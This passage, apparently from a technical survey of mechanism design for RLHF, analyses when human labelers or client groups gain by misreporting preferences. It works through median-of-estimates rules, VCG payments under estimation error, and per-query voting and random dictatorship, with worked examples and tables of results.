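If the algorithm has to estimate i's weight as well, the argument gives a limit on the gain. Suppose the true weight θ is positive, and the interval from truthful answers contains it. The upper end is then positive, as it would be if the algorithm had observed θ. If the lower end is also positive, the outcome is the same as with exact observation, and no lie can improve on it. If the lower end is 0 or less, the policy may be neutral when it would otherwise have been 1, which costs the labeler θ. But in this case the interval contains both 0 and θ, so θ is at most the full width of the interval, or twice its half-width w. Adding up all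 d features gives

gain from misreporting ≤ 2(w₁ + w₂ + … + w_d)

whenever the truthful intervals contain the true weights. When they do not, which happens with probability at most δ, the gain on each feature can be as large as twice the size of the weight.

This limit depends only on labeler i's own data, as the limit in Theorem 4.1 was meant to. If each interval covers the ellipsoid's full width along its feature, the half-widths sum to at most √d · f · κᵢ. The gain is then at most 2√d · f · κᵢ. This bound shrinks as 1/√n, but it is √d times the limit from the original proof.

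That proof also assumes "by definition" that the policy chosen from i's truthful answers is worth at least as much to labeler i in the worst case as the policy the algorithm would choose if it observed i's parameter. With ellipsoids, this can be false. Suppose A and B are as before, i's true parameter is (0.12, 0.12), the estimate is exactly right, and i's confidence set is a disc with radius 0.03. If the algorithm observed the parameter, it would choose (1, 1), which would be worth at least 0.02. With the disc, i's weight on either feature could be 0.09, so (1, 1) could be worth −0.01 and the algorithm chooses the neutral policy. But the neutral policy is worth 0 to labeler i, while (1, 1) is worth at least 0.20 to i anywhere in the disc.

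In this example, labeler i loses 0.24, which exceeds the proof's bound of 0.08, and could recover the loss by exaggerating. The step in the proof is valid with separate intervals because the estimated policy then differs from the observed one only on features where i's interval reaches or crosses 0. On those features, the neutral choice is worth exactly 0 to labeler i, and the alternative could be worth 0 or less.

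### What separate intervals cost and simplify

Separate intervals are easier to compute with than ellipsoids because the algorithm needs only two medians per feature, one of the lower ends and one of the upper ends.

Interval confidence sets make the algorithm more cautious than a ball does, because they allow every weight to take its worst value at the same time. Suppose a single labeler has ten features, each with an estimated weight of 0.6, and the comparisons cover all of them equally well. With a ball, the algorithm leaves the neutral policy once the radius falls below 1.9. With intervals, each half-width has to fall below 0.6. If each half-width equals the ball's radius, this takes ten times as many comparisons.

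The intervals can be somewhat narrower than the ball, because each has to contain only a single weight and the designer can divide the accepted chance of failure among them. For ten features and 95% confidence overall, the usual large-sample approximation gives intervals that extend 2.8 standard errors from the estimate, while the ball extends 4.3. The designer then needs about four times as many comparisons, rather than ten times as many. Labelers with weak but consistent preferences across many features would lose the most, because their honest answers would more often leave the policy neutral.

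The repair also still requires the attainable set to be a box, with a separate interval for each feature, and the set can fail to be one for reasons unrelated to confidence. In the model of Wojtowicz and colleagues, the attainable set is a zonotope, a shape formed by adding together line segments, one for each query the system will face. It is a box only if the two outputs in every query differ on a single feature. When outputs differ on several features, as when one answer is both longer and more formal than the other, choosing the best value for each feature separately may give a combination that no policy can achieve.

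A designer can also apply pessimism to incentives. *Learning to Lead* (2025) studies a principal who sets rules for strategic agents while still estimating the rewards that drive their behavior. The method keeps only the rules under which honest reporting is optimal for every reward matrix in the confidence set, with a tiny margin to ensure that honesty is strictly better than lying. A wider confidence set therefore leaves the principal with fewer rules to choose from, whereas in the median algorithm it gives labelers more to gain from exaggerating.

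This approach does not transfer directly to RLHF, where the reports are themselves the noisy data. In the one-feature example, every rule that is exactly strategyproof for all weights must ignore the labeler's answers, so a designer who kept only such rules would learn nothing. The designer would have to tolerate a small gain from lying and could then search for the best rule within that tolerance.

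### Welfare when labelers exaggerate

If labelers exaggerate, the effect on the group depends on whose preferences the exaggeration protects. Kleine Buening and colleagues show in Proposition 4.3 that if each labeler follows a weakly dominant strategy (one at least as good as any other, whatever the others report), then with probability at least 1 − δ the welfare loss is within the same limit as under truthful answers.

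The proposition applies only if a dominant strategy exists, which requires a cap on how strong a preference labelers can claim. In the one-feature example, claiming a higher weight always makes labeler 3 slightly more likely to get the preferred policy. Claiming 6 is better than claiming 3, and 12 is better than 6, so without a cap there is no best claim. With a cap, the dominant strategy for one feature is to claim the strongest weight allowed. With several features, claiming a strong weight on one can hide the direction of the labeler's preference on another, and the best combination may depend on what the other labelers report.

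An earlier example showed that exaggeration can lower welfare, although Kleine Buening and colleagues remark in their proof that it "cannot worsen the suboptimality". With wide intervals, this can happen even without estimation error. Suppose three labelers have true weights of −1, 0.05 and 0.05 on one feature, and each interval extends 0.5 on either side of a correct estimate. The average weight is −0.3, so the best policy for the group is z = −1, with an average utility of 0.3. If all three answer truthfully, the median could be anything from −0.45 to 0.55, so the algorithm chooses z = 0 and the welfare loss is 0.3.

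If the two labelers with weak preferences both answer as if their weights were 3, their intervals lie well above 0 and the algorithm chooses z = 1. Each of them gains 0.05, while the other labeler loses 1. The average utility falls to −0.3, and the welfare loss doubles to 0.6. Exaggeration makes the policy match the sign of the median, but the average has the opposite sign, so the neutral policy produced by honest answers was a better compromise.

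This example is consistent with the proposition. With three labelers, one feature and δ at 5%, the part of the limit that covers the difference between median and average is 1.17 if its constant is 1, so both losses are within the limit. Because the upper limit applies equally to honest and exaggerated answers, we cannot use it to tell which leads to a better outcome.

When exaggerated answers reveal every sign correctly, a tighter limit holds because the algorithm chooses the best policy for the true median. On one feature, its welfare loss is at most the difference between the median and the average weight, multiplied by the difference in z between the chosen policy and the best one. In the example, this is 0.35 times 2, or 0.7, just above the actual loss of 0.6. The limit has no term for estimation error, so exaggeration improves the guarantee even in a case where it makes the outcome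 worse.

If honest answers would leave the policy neutral, the group loses average utility equal to the absolute value of its average weight, compared with its best policy. Exaggeration eliminates this loss when the median and average weights have the same sign, and doubles it when they have opposite signs. With weights of −0.05, 0.05 and 1, for example, exaggeration moves z from 0 to 1 and raises average utility from 0 to 0.33.

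In a symmetric population, the remark is usually right. If labelers' weights come from a normal distribution centered on 0, the median and the average of a large group have the same sign about 79% of the time. When the signs differ, the average tends to be close to 0, so choosing the wrong sign loses little welfare. Exaggeration then achieves about 80% of the best possible welfare on average, while always staying neutral achieves none. Exaggeration is dangerous when the population is skewed, for example when most people slightly like a feature that seriously harms a few. Honest answers from the majority would be too inconsistent to move a pessimistic algorithm away from the neutral policy, and under this rule the minority has no other protection.

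## Payments computed from estimated rewards

The median rule leaves labelers little reason to exaggerate, but it lets a majority with weak preferences outvote a few people whom the policy seriously harms. Payments let an algorithm use the strength of preferences, because when labelers have to pay for changing the policy, a false claim may cost them more than the change is worth. But the algorithm has to compute both the payments and the policy from estimated rewards.

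### The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payment

The best-known rule of this kind is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism. It chooses the outcome with the highest total reported value and then charges each participant. *VCG Mechanism Design with Unknown Agent Values under Stochastic Bandit Feedback* (Kandasamy, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) describes the charge as the loss that a participant's presence causes the others. It equals the highest total value the others could have had without the participant, minus the total they get from the chosen outcome.

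Suppose labeler 1 values outcome A at 1.0 and B at 0.7, while labeler 2 values A at 0 and B at 0.4. The totals are 1.0 for A and 1.1 for B, so the mechanism chooses B. Labeler 1 pays nothing, because the mechanism would choose B without labeler 1 too, and ends up with 0.7. Labeler 2 pays 0.3, because without labeler 2 the mechanism would choose A, which labeler 1 values 0.3 more than B. That leaves labeler 2 with 0.1. Labeler 1 could get A by claiming to value it at 1.2, but would then have to pay the 0.4 that labeler 2 loses, and would end up with 0.6 instead of 0.7.

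For the general argument, write v(x) for a participant's true value of outcome x and W(x) for the others' total reported value. After the payment, the participant has

v(x) + W(x) − (the highest possible W)

The last term does not depend on the participant's report, and the mechanism maximizes the rest if the report is truthful, so no lie can do better than the truth. This argument holds for any set of outcomes, so the attainable policies need not form a box. The impossibility theorem does not apply because it covers only rules without payments.

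In the earlier example with weights of −1, 0.05 and 0.05 on one feature, VCG sets z to −1, the best policy for the group. The labeler with a weight of −1 pays 0.2. A labeler with a weight of 0.05 could still push z to 1 by claiming a weight of 3, but would pay 1.9 for a change worth only 0.1 to them.

### What estimation error does

Suppose the algorithm estimates labeler 1's value for A at 1.15 instead of 1.0. The estimated total for A is then 1.15, so the algorithm chooses A. Labeler 1 pays 0.4 and ends up with 0.6. If labeler 1 had understated A enough to bring the estimate below 1.1, the algorithm would have chosen B and labeler 1 would have ended up with 0.7, so the estimation error lets labeler 1 gain 0.1 by lying.

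A general bound limits such gains. Let v̂ be the estimate from truthful answers, and suppose it is within ε of v for every possible outcome. Let x be the outcome the algorithm chooses from truthful answers and y any outcome that a lie could bring about. Then

v(x) + W(x) ≥ v̂(x) + W(x) − ε ≥ v̂(y) + W(y) − ε ≥ v(y) + W(y) − 2ε

The middle step holds because the algorithm chose x over y. Misreporting therefore gains a labeler at most 2ε. The bound is tight when the errors on the two outcomes have opposite signs. If the algorithm also underestimates B by 0.15 for labeler 1, and labeler 2 values B at 0.59, the algorithm still chooses A (1.15 against 1.14), and labeler 1 could gain 0.29 by misreporting.

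The proof does not depend on how accurate W is. Errors in the other labelers' values can lead to a worse policy or a wrong charge, but they give this labeler no reason to lie. Under the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, by contrast, uncertainty about one labeler could let another benefit from lying, even when the second labeler's parameter was known exactly.

The bound requires accuracy on every outcome, for the same reason that the median algorithm's limit required uniform coverage. In the linear model, if the ellipsoid contains the true parameter, ε is at most f · κᵢ, so the gain is at most 2f · κᵢ. Like the median algorithm's limit, this one shrinks as 1/√n, but it requires no box and comes with a rule that targets welfare directly.

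VCG also changes what a labeler with noisy answers should do. In the one-feature example with 25 comparisons, the weights of labelers 1 and 2 cancel out, so labeler 3, whose weight is 0.2, pays nothing under either policy and still gains 0.12 by exaggerating. But suppose labeler 3 doesn't know the sum of the others' weights, which is equally likely to be any number between −2 and 2. When answering truthfully, labeler 3 then loses about 0.04 on average to estimation error. Answering as if their weight were 3 loses them about 0.80, because they often pay more for a policy than it is worth to them, a risk this exaggeration did not carry under the median rule.

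However, this improvement requires the algorithm to estimate the size of a strong preference as well as its sign. Under VCG, a labeler with a weight of 3 can gain up to about 1.6/√n, compared with 0.68/√n for a labeler with a weight near 0, because strong weights are harder to estimate. With 25 comparisons, a labeler with a weight of 3 also has a 30% chance of giving the same answer every time, which makes the MLE infinite. Nobody can then outbid that labeler unless the algorithm caps its estimates.

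Comparisons also don't measure preferences in money, and collecting more of them cannot solve this problem. Suppose the platform counts one unit of reward as one dollar, but that unit is worth two dollars to labeler 1. In the first example, A is then worth $2.00 to labeler 1 and B is worth $1.40. If labeler 1 answers truthfully, the result is B. If labeler 1 answers as if all their preferences were twice as strong, the result is A with a charge of $0.40, which leaves $1.60. Labeler 1 therefore gains $0.20 by exaggerating, even if the algorithm estimates every reward perfectly.

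### Client groups that share a model

*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024, since revised) applies VCG payments to language models. A provider fine-tunes one model for several groups, such as departments of a company or hospitals in the same city. Each group reports its size and a reward model that its members share. Rewards cannot be negative, and each group scales its rewards so that either their sum or their maximum is 1. The provider maximizes the groups' total expected reward, weighted by size, minus a penalty for moving away from the initial model.

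Sun and colleagues first show that this training rule gives groups a reason to lie if the provider charges nothing. The exception is a group that gives every output the same reward, because it doesn't care which model it gets. Any other group whose lowest reward is above 0 can gain by lying, whatever the others report, as long as the trained model gives every output a nonzero probability. The group reports a lower reward for its least favorite output. If its rewards must sum to 1, it also raises its reported reward for its favorite by the same amount. The trained model then produces the favorite more often and the least favorite less often. The remaining outputs all become more likely or all become less likely, but either way the group's expected reward rises.

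Groups whose lowest reward is already 0 cannot tell this lie. For them, Sun and colleagues calculate how a small change in each reported reward affects the group's expected reward. For strongly convex, smooth penalties, they give conditions on this effect under which the group gains from some small lie, and they argue that these conditions are very likely to hold.

For example, suppose there are two outputs, A and B, and two groups with one member each. Group 1's rewards are 1 for A and 0.5 for B, and group 2's are the reverse. The initial model gives each output half the time, and the penalty is the KL divergence with a weight of 1. Truthful reports leave the model unchanged, and each group gets 0.75. If group 1 reports a reward of 0 for B, the model gives A 62% of the time and group 1 gets 0.81.

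The payment rule is VCG with the penalty included in W, the other groups' part of the objective. In the example, group 1 pays 0.03 and ends up with 0.72 if it reports honestly, but pays 0.12 and ends up with 0.69 if it lies. Sun and colleagues prove that under this rule, reporting both size and rewards honestly is optimal, charges are never negative, and no honest group ends up with less than 0. The rule requires an objective that sums the groups' values, so it does not extend to MaxMin-RLHF.

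They also show that the designer has little freedom to choose other payments. If small changes in the reports cause only small changes in the trained model, as with a KL penalty, any two truthful payment rules differ only by an amount that does not depend on the group's own report. A provider that never pays groups must therefore charge at least the VCG amount.

#### Noisy reward models

Theorem 4.12 covers errors in the reward models the provider uses. If every reward the provider uses is within ε of the reported reward for the same output, a group with wᵢ members can gain at most 2wᵢε by misreporting its rewards. The proof follows the same steps as the general bound, starting from the fact that if two reward models differ by at most ε on every output, any language model's expected rewards under the two also differ by at most ε. Similar reasoning shows that these errors lower the training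 objective by at most 2ε times the total number of members. With groups of 3 and 7 members and an ε of 0.05, the larger group can gain at most 0.7, and the objective falls by at most 1.0.

The theorem takes ε as given, so it does not determine how many comparisons a group needs. Sun and colleagues give one example of noise, the error from judging a model by a sample of its outputs. When rewards are estimated from Bradley-Terry-Luce answers, no fixed ε holds with certainty, so the bound needs an extra term for cases in which the estimate is far off.

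The proof needs accurate expected rewards only for the models that the provider might choose. It does not need an accurate reward for every output, which seems infeasible because a language model can produce any sequence of words. Under a KL penalty with weight λ, training multiplies the probability of any output by at most e^(w/λ), where w is the total number of members. With ten members and a λ of 5, this factor is 7.4. An output that the initial model gives once in a million times stays below eight in a million, so even a large error in its reward barely changes the expected reward. The reward models must be accurate across the outputs that the initial model gives fairly often, including those that nobody favors.

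A KL penalty also permits a much better bound than 2wᵢε if the provider can reach any distribution over outputs. The objective then falls short of its maximum by exactly λ times the KL divergence of the chosen model from the best one. An error of at most ε in each of group i's rewards changes the total reward of an output by at most wᵢε. By Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded variables, the divergence is then at most wᵢ²ε²/(2λ²), so

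gain from misreporting ≤ wᵢ²ε² / (2λ)

With five members, a λ of 5 and an ε of 0.05, the gain is 0.006, while the theorem's bound is 0.5. If ε shrinks as 1/√n, the gain shrinks as 1/n. With these payments, a penalty reduces the remaining incentive to misreport, although under the median rule it made exaggeration profitable even without estimation error.

#### The experiments

Sun and colleagues tested the rule on the language model Llama-2 7B. In the assistant task, one group cares about harmless answers and the other about humor. In the summarization task, one group values quality and the other faithfulness. The groups have 3 and 7 members, 5 and 5, or 7 and 3. To save computation, the researchers trained one model per reward and blended these models into a finite set of hybrids, from which the provider chooses the best.

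Group 1 lied either by multiplying its reported size by a factor or by reporting a reward model that exaggerated its disagreement with the other group. Both lies gave group 1 a model it valued more, which confirms that a group can benefit from lying when there are no charges. With charges, honesty gave group 1 the highest utility in every case.

A further test used published results for three groups that value helpfulness, harmlessness and humor. With groups of 4, 5 and 3 members, group 1 did as follows when it misstated its size:

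| Claimed size ÷ true size | Value to group 1 | Charge | Left after charge | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 6.51 |
| 1 (honest) | 1.05 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 6.94 |
| 1.5 | 1.05 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 6.94 |
| 2 | 3.54 | 5.37 | −1.83 | 4.68 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 6.51 | −2.51 | 4.00 |

Without charges, group 1 could have nearly quadrupled the model's value to itself by tripling its claimed size, which would have cut total welfare by 42%. A 50% overstatement changed nothing, because the provider was choosing from a finite set of models and the same one was still best. Small estimation errors would often be harmless for the same reason. When they do change which model is chosen, the outcome jumps, so the bound of 2wᵢε applies instead of the better one.

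In a synthetic test with five groups and ten outputs, averaged over 100,000 draws, group 1 shifted a little reported reward from its least favorite output to its favorite. A shift of 0.001 raised the model's value to the group by 0.0011 but left the group 0.00001 worse off after the charge. Doubling the shift doubled the gain in value and quadrupled the net loss. The net loss follows the same quadratic pattern as the better bound, so small departures from the truth, whether from lies or noise, leave a group only slightly worse off.

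In all of these experiments, the provider received each reported reward model exactly, with no estimation error. The theorem already shows that honesty is optimal in that case, so the results after charges mainly illustrate the proof. The gains before charges are more informative, because the theory does not predict how large they are in real models.

### Reports of probabilities

A platform could avoid estimating a parameter by asking each labeler for a probability distribution over the candidate answers, showing how much they like each one, instead of a choice between two outputs. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) takes this approach. The platform combines the reported distributions into one, and a labeler's utility depends on how far the combined distribution is from their own and on a cost that the mechanism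 imposes. Park and colleagues design the cost to make truthful reporting optimal and show that their way of combining the reports maximizes social welfare. Because the platform receives the distributions directly, the guarantee has no error term that shrinks with the number of comparisons.

Suppose, for example, that utility falls with the squared distance, so the average of the reports maximizes welfare, and that the cost is the VCG charge. Three labelers' true probabilities for an answer are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, which average 0.6. If the first labeler reports 1.0 instead of 0.9, the average rises to 0.633, which is closer to 0.9 and raises that labeler's utility by 0.019 before charges. But the charge rises by 0.022, from 0.045 to 0.067, so lying leaves the labeler worse off.

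A probability contains much more information than a choice. If labelers know they have a 55% chance of preferring one output and report it, the platform can calculate the reward difference of 0.2 from that single report, whereas 25 comparisons could not reliably distinguish this difference from 0. However, people may not know their preferences this precisely. A labeler who rounds 55% to the nearest ten percent reports either 50% or 60%, which correspond to reward differences of 0 and 0.41, so rounding reintroduces estimation error.

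Labelers in this model also care about the combined opinion rather than the policy the platform trains from it. If training changes which answers the system favors, a labeler who cares about the final policy may again have a reason to lie.

### Values that the mechanism has to learn

Kandasamy and colleagues study participants who do not know their own values in advance, such as customers of a cloud service who learn what a service level is worth only by using it. In each round, the mechanism assigns service levels and charges prices. Each customer then reports a noisy reward, and the mechanism uses these reports in later rounds. Customers have many chances to manipulate and can accept losses early to gain later.

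When the algorithm uses separate rounds for exploration, a customer can gain at most on the order of T^(2/3) in total over T rounds by lying, ignoring logarithms and factors that depend on the problem. The maximum average gain per round therefore shrinks as T^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many rounds. A second version explores by favoring options that might be good. Its bound on the gain from lying is multiplied by the number of customers, but an honest customer's possible total loss from being overcharged grows only as √T, compared with T^(2/3) in the first version.

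Kandasamy and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can stay closer to true VCG than order T^(2/3), even if everyone is honest. Their measure combines shortfalls in welfare, the customers' utilities and the seller's utility, so this lower limit does not show that gains from lying must shrink this slowly. Part of the difficulty is setting prices, because a customer's charge depends on the outcome that would be best without that customer, which the mechanism may not otherwise need to try.

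RLHF usually works from a fixed set of answers, which is closer to the setting of *Pessimism meets VCG* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2022). They learn a VCG mechanism from recorded sequences of a seller's actions and the rewards that agents reported. They call a mechanism asymptotically truthful if the gain from lying shrinks as some power of the number of sequences, N, whatever the other agents report. Under their algorithm, this gain shrinks at a rate of N^(−1/3) if the data sufficiently cover all policies and the fitted functions can represent the true values. For their welfare guarantee, it is enough for the data to cover the best policy. Kleine Buening and colleagues' guarantees differ in the same way, with truthfulness assuming broader coverage than welfare.

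Lyu and colleagues choose the policy pessimistically, but prices require a separate choice. An agent's price is the estimated best total reward for the others without that agent, minus their estimated total under the chosen policy. Underestimating the first total and overestimating the second lowers prices, so uncertainty reduces the seller's revenue. Doing the opposite raises prices, so the agents pay more because of uncertainty. Lyu and colleagues suggest the lower prices for public goods and the higher prices for a company that wants to maximize profit.

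This choice also affects which lies can benefit a labeler. In the first example of this section, suppose labeler 2's value for A could be anywhere from −0.15 to 0.15, while the data cover B perfectly. A mechanism with low prices estimates labeler 2's loss from choosing A as 0.25 instead of 0.4. Labeler 1 can then overstate A, pay 0.25 and end up with 0.75, compared with 0.70 for honesty. The general bound does not rule this out, because the mechanism no longer uses the same W to choose the outcome and to set the price. With low prices, Lyu and colleagues' limit on the gain from lying depends on how well the data cover the policy that the lie leads to. With high prices, it depends on how well they cover the policy that honesty leads to, since high prices may overcharge an honest labeler.

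*Learning to Lead* instead allows only rules under which honest reporting is best for every type of agent, by a small margin, across the whole confidence set. In a version with prices, suppose A is worth between 0.15 and 0.25 more than B to one type of client, and between 0.35 and 0.45 more to another. A provider that offers B for free and A for 0.30 can be sure that both types will choose honestly, the first choosing B and the second A. If the intervals widen to 0.05–0.35 and 0.25–0.55, no price guarantees this for all possible values.

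The method in *Learning to Lead* can keep the confidence set tiny because its agents answer without the randomness of the Bradley-Terry-Luce model. They report whichever type serves them best, so the principal can locate their rewards by a kind of binary search. With an accuracy parameter n, the set has radius n^(−40) after on the order of (log n)⁵ rounds. Confidence sets built from Bradley-Terry-Luce answers shrink far more slowly.

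Agents might still lie now to influence later rules, so the principal waits before using what it learns. If agents discount the next round by a factor γ and rewards are at most B in size, a delay of ℓ rounds limits the gain from lying to 2Bγ^ℓ/(1 − γ). With a γ of 0.9, the limit is about 0.11B for a delay of 49 rounds and about 2 × 10⁻⁸B for a delay of 196. The principal's total loss over T rounds, compared with knowing all rewards in advance, grows as √T · (log T)³, with a constant that grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

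The guarantee of honesty is only asymptotic. It requires the gain from misreporting that remains after the delay to be smaller than the margin in the constraints, which is n^(−40). With γ = 0.9 and the algorithm's delay of about (log n)² rounds, this happens only when n exceeds roughly 10^165.

### Hired labelers and paying clients

Companies normally pay labelers, so charging them seems impractical. A platform could deduct the VCG charge from a fixed fee without changing the incentives, because the fee does not depend on the answers. But labelers would then lose pay whenever their answers changed the outcome at others' expense. Preferences would also count in proportion to willingness to pay, so a labeler to whom a dollar matters twice as much would do best to answer as if their preferences were half as strong. Schemes that pay labelers for agreeing with one another avoid these charges but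 have other problems.

Exact VCG charges are also hard to compute, because they require retraining the model once for each participant, with that participant left out. With 100 labelers, that means 100 extra training runs. Sun and colleagues propose two shortcuts. The provider can compare the final model with versions saved during its training. This requires no extra training but loses the strict guarantee of honesty, because a group's report affects the saved versions. Alternatively, the provider can train a model without each group and stop early, which preserves honesty but can make some charges negative.

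These objections matter less when the participants are a few organizations that buy a shared model. Clients already pay for the service and can often put a money value on it. Kandasamy and colleagues point out that a cloud customer can measure revenue or the share of queries finished on time and report it automatically. They also note that the provider may be one team serving other teams in the same organization. With few participants, the mechanism needs only a handful of extra training runs, which is more affordable than hundreds.

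But VCG charges may not cover the cost of training. If the groups want nearly the same model, they impose little loss on one another and so pay little. Sun and colleagues prove that if a truthful rule must never leave an honest group worse off than if it got and paid nothing, then in some cases the rule can charge only negligibly more than the VCG amount. A fixed surcharge large enough to cover training could therefore drive some groups away.

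The guarantee also treats each group as a single actor. A hospital's reward model still comes from comparisons by its staff, and charging the hospital gives an individual doctor no reason to answer honestly. A doctor who wants the shared model to favor one specialty has the same incentives as a labeler in ordinary RLHF.

Labelers who cooperate can also avoid the charges. If three labelers have weights of −1, 0.05 and 0.05, either of the two with weak preferences would have to pay 1.9 to change the policy alone. If those two both claim a weight of 3, the policy changes and neither pays anything, because either claim alone would outweigh the third labeler. A few departments that know each other's interests could coordinate such claims more easily than anonymous labelers could.

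## Voting, reweighting and scoring that use each answer directly

VCG payments depend on how strongly each labeler prefers one output to another. The direction of a preference is easier to observe than its strength, because each answer names the better of two outputs. An algorithm can count that answer as a vote, check it against a fact learned later, or pay the labeler based on other labelers' answers.

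### A vote on every query

Wojtowicz and colleagues start from the queries a system will face after training, each a choice between two outputs. If the outputs' features differ by the vector a, and the policy picks the first output with probability p, the query contributes (p − 1/2)a. The average contribution over all queries is the policy's impact vector, ψ. It equals the policy feature vector minus the feature vector of a policy that tosses a coin on every query. A labeler's utility, relative to that of the coin-tossing policy, is the inner product of θ and ψ.

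The attainable impact vectors need not form a box. Suppose the system faces two queries equally often, with feature differences of (1, 0) and (1, 1). Always picking the first output gives an impact of (1/2, 1/4), the highest attainable value on both features. No other policy reaches 1/2 on the first feature, so no policy can combine that value with an impact below 1/4 on the second, as a box would require.

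The policy can answer each query without regard to the others, so voting by query does not need a box. A labeler's reported parameter determines which output they vote for in each query. An aggregator turns the votes on a query into a probability of picking each output. An extra vote for an output must never make that output less likely, and a unanimous vote must decide the query. Majority rule and picking each output with probability proportional to its votes both meet these conditions.

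Every such rule is strategyproof (Theorem 2). A labeler's utility is a sum with one term per query, and the labeler's report affects each term only through the vote on that query. Voting for the preferred output never lowers the term. A labeler who reports the true parameter votes for the preferred output on every query, so no false report can give a higher utility.

In an earlier example without a box, output a had features (1/2, 1/2), output b had features (3/4, 0), and three labelers had the parameters (1, 0.4), (0.5, 0.1) and (0.6, 1). The median rule chose a, but labeler 1 could change the choice to b by hiding a preference for the second feature. In a vote between the two outputs, labelers 1 and 2 prefer b, so b wins and labeler 1 has no reason to misreport. However, average utility is 0.525 with b and 0.6 with a. The vote chooses the output with lower average utility because it ignores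 how much labeler 3 prefers a.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single parameter can produce any impact in the interior of the attainable set and come arbitrarily close to any impact on its boundary. Settling thousands of queries separately therefore does not require a very irregular policy. The resulting model may answer some queries differently from the vote, but it gives each labeler the same utility as the vote would.

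### Random dictatorship and the cost of voting

Random dictatorship draws a labeler with fixed probabilities and deploys that labeler's favorite policy. Drawing a new labeler for each query gives everyone the same expected utility as drawing once. A single model that gives each answer as often as the lottery would also does this, so a provider need not train one model per labeler. For example, if two labelers prefer b, one prefers a, and each is equally likely to be drawn, the model picks b two-thirds of the time.

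The theorems that single out random dictatorship allow people a much wider range of preferences than linear utilities do. With linear utilities, other rules are possible, including majority votes on each query, but nobody has an explicit description of all of them.

Counting votes has the same weakness as taking medians. With the earlier weights of −1, 0.05 and 0.05 on one feature, majority rule gives an average utility of −0.3 and a random dictatorship −0.1, compared with 0.3 for the best policy and 0 for tossing a coin. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a random dictatorship's share of the best attainable welfare can be arbitrarily small, whatever probabilities the designer chooses. Their worst case also sets one strong preference against many weak ones.

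To measure how much welfare is lost in practice, they fitted a reward parameter to each person's answers in four datasets. In one, people chose which of two patients should receive a kidney. In another, they chose which organization should receive donated food. The Moral Machine dataset contains choices about whom to save in trolley problems, and Community Alignment contains choices between language model responses. The majority margin in the table is the share of people who favor the more popular option minus the share who favor the other, averaged over queries. The last column shows how much welfare a random dictatorship with equal probabilities loses compared with the best policy.

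| Dataset | Answers per person | Accuracy on held-out answers | Majority margin | Welfare loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 480 | 87.8% | 0.66 | 15.7% |
| Community Alignment | 57 | 74.5% | 0.60 | 26.0% |
| Food donation | 45 | 79.5% | 0.52 | 31.0% |
| Moral Machine | 69 | 60.1% | 0.41 | 41.8% |

These losses are far below the worst case and are larger where people disagree more. At high choice precision, random dictatorship also spread utility more evenly than the welfare-maximizing policy or ordinary pooled training, but it left some of the 2,387 people in Community Alignment worse off than coin tossing would have.

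A designer can prevent such harm by maximizing welfare subject to a minimum utility for each person, which Wojtowicz and colleagues also study. But this minimum again gives labelers a reason to exaggerate. In the example with weights of −1, 0.05 and 0.05, suppose nobody's utility may fall below −0.02. The algorithm then sets z to −0.4 instead of −1. If a labeler with a weight of 0.05 claims 0.5, the algorithm must raise z to −0.04, and that labeler's true utility improves from −0.02 to −0.002.

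### Pooled answers as votes

Wojtowicz and colleagues show that ordinary RLHF, which pools everyone's answers, is also close to a vote. If the training queries have the same distribution as the queries the system will face, the fitted model gives each labeler the same utility as a lottery would. For each query, the lottery randomly picks one of the labelers who answered it in training and copies that labeler's noisy answer.

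Labelers can gain by exaggerating under this lottery (Corollary 3). Suppose three labelers each supply a third of the answers, and one output in every pair has one unit more of a single feature. A labeler whose weight is 0.2 but who answers as if it were 3 shifts the model's choice in their favor and gains about 0.027. Exaggerating further gains slightly more, so no misreport is optimal.

The gain from exaggerating does not shrink with more data, unlike the gain under the median rule. Labelers gain because the model reproduces how often they choose each output, so they would gain even if it measured those frequencies perfectly. The size of the labeler pool limits the gain. On any query, a labeler can gain at most 0.28 times their share of the answers, reached at a reward difference of about 1.3. If 100 labelers supply equal shares, one of them can gain at most 0.0028.

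If all labelers exaggerate without limit, each of them always names the preferred output, and pooled training turns into a random dictatorship. The same happens if labelers are naturally decisive. Corollary 4 bounds the distance between the two impact vectors by

A · Σ λₙ · e^(−η·mₙ)

where λₙ is labeler n's share of the answers, mₙ is the smallest reward difference that labeler n has on any query, and A is the average length of the feature differences. The precision η multiplies every reward difference, so a higher η means more consistent answers. If mₙ is 0.2 for everyone, the bound is 0.82A at a precision of 1 and 0.007A at a precision of 25. It is weak when some labeler is almost indifferent on even one query, though that labeler has little at stake there.

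These results affect what a platform should ask labelers to do. If it asks them to name the output with the higher reward, and they can do so reliably, honest answers are optimal under pooled training. Under the median of MLEs, labelers given this instruction still had a reason to lie when there were several features.

This holds even for small samples if the system later faces exactly the queries in the training data. The fitted model then matches the recorded answers, and each answer shifts the impact vector toward the chosen output by half the feature difference, divided by the total number of answers. So naming the preferred output is the best choice on every pair, even for a labeler who answers only once. But on new queries the model must extrapolate, and a labeler may be able to steer the extrapolation with a false answer.

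### Votes inferred from few answers

No labeler can vote on every query a language model will receive, so voting by query also requires the algorithm to estimate each labeler's parameter and use it to predict the missing votes. Wojtowicz and colleagues set this step aside, but it brings back the original problem of getting truthful reports when labelers' parameters must be estimated.

They describe every strategyproof rule as a menu. The other labelers' reports determine a set of attainable impacts, and the rule picks the one that ranks highest under labeler n's reported parameter. If the algorithm has only an estimate of that parameter, it picks the impact that ranks highest under the estimate. A truthful labeler may then get an impact that isn't the best under their true parameter, and exaggerating can make this less likely.

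With one feature, the sign of a labeler's estimated weight determines all their predicted votes, so majority rule gives the same incentives as the plain median. A decisive labeler with a weight of 0.2 who answers 25 comparisons still gains 0.12 by exaggerating. Under a random dictatorship with three labelers, the gain is 0.04, because each labeler has a one-third chance of deciding the outcome.

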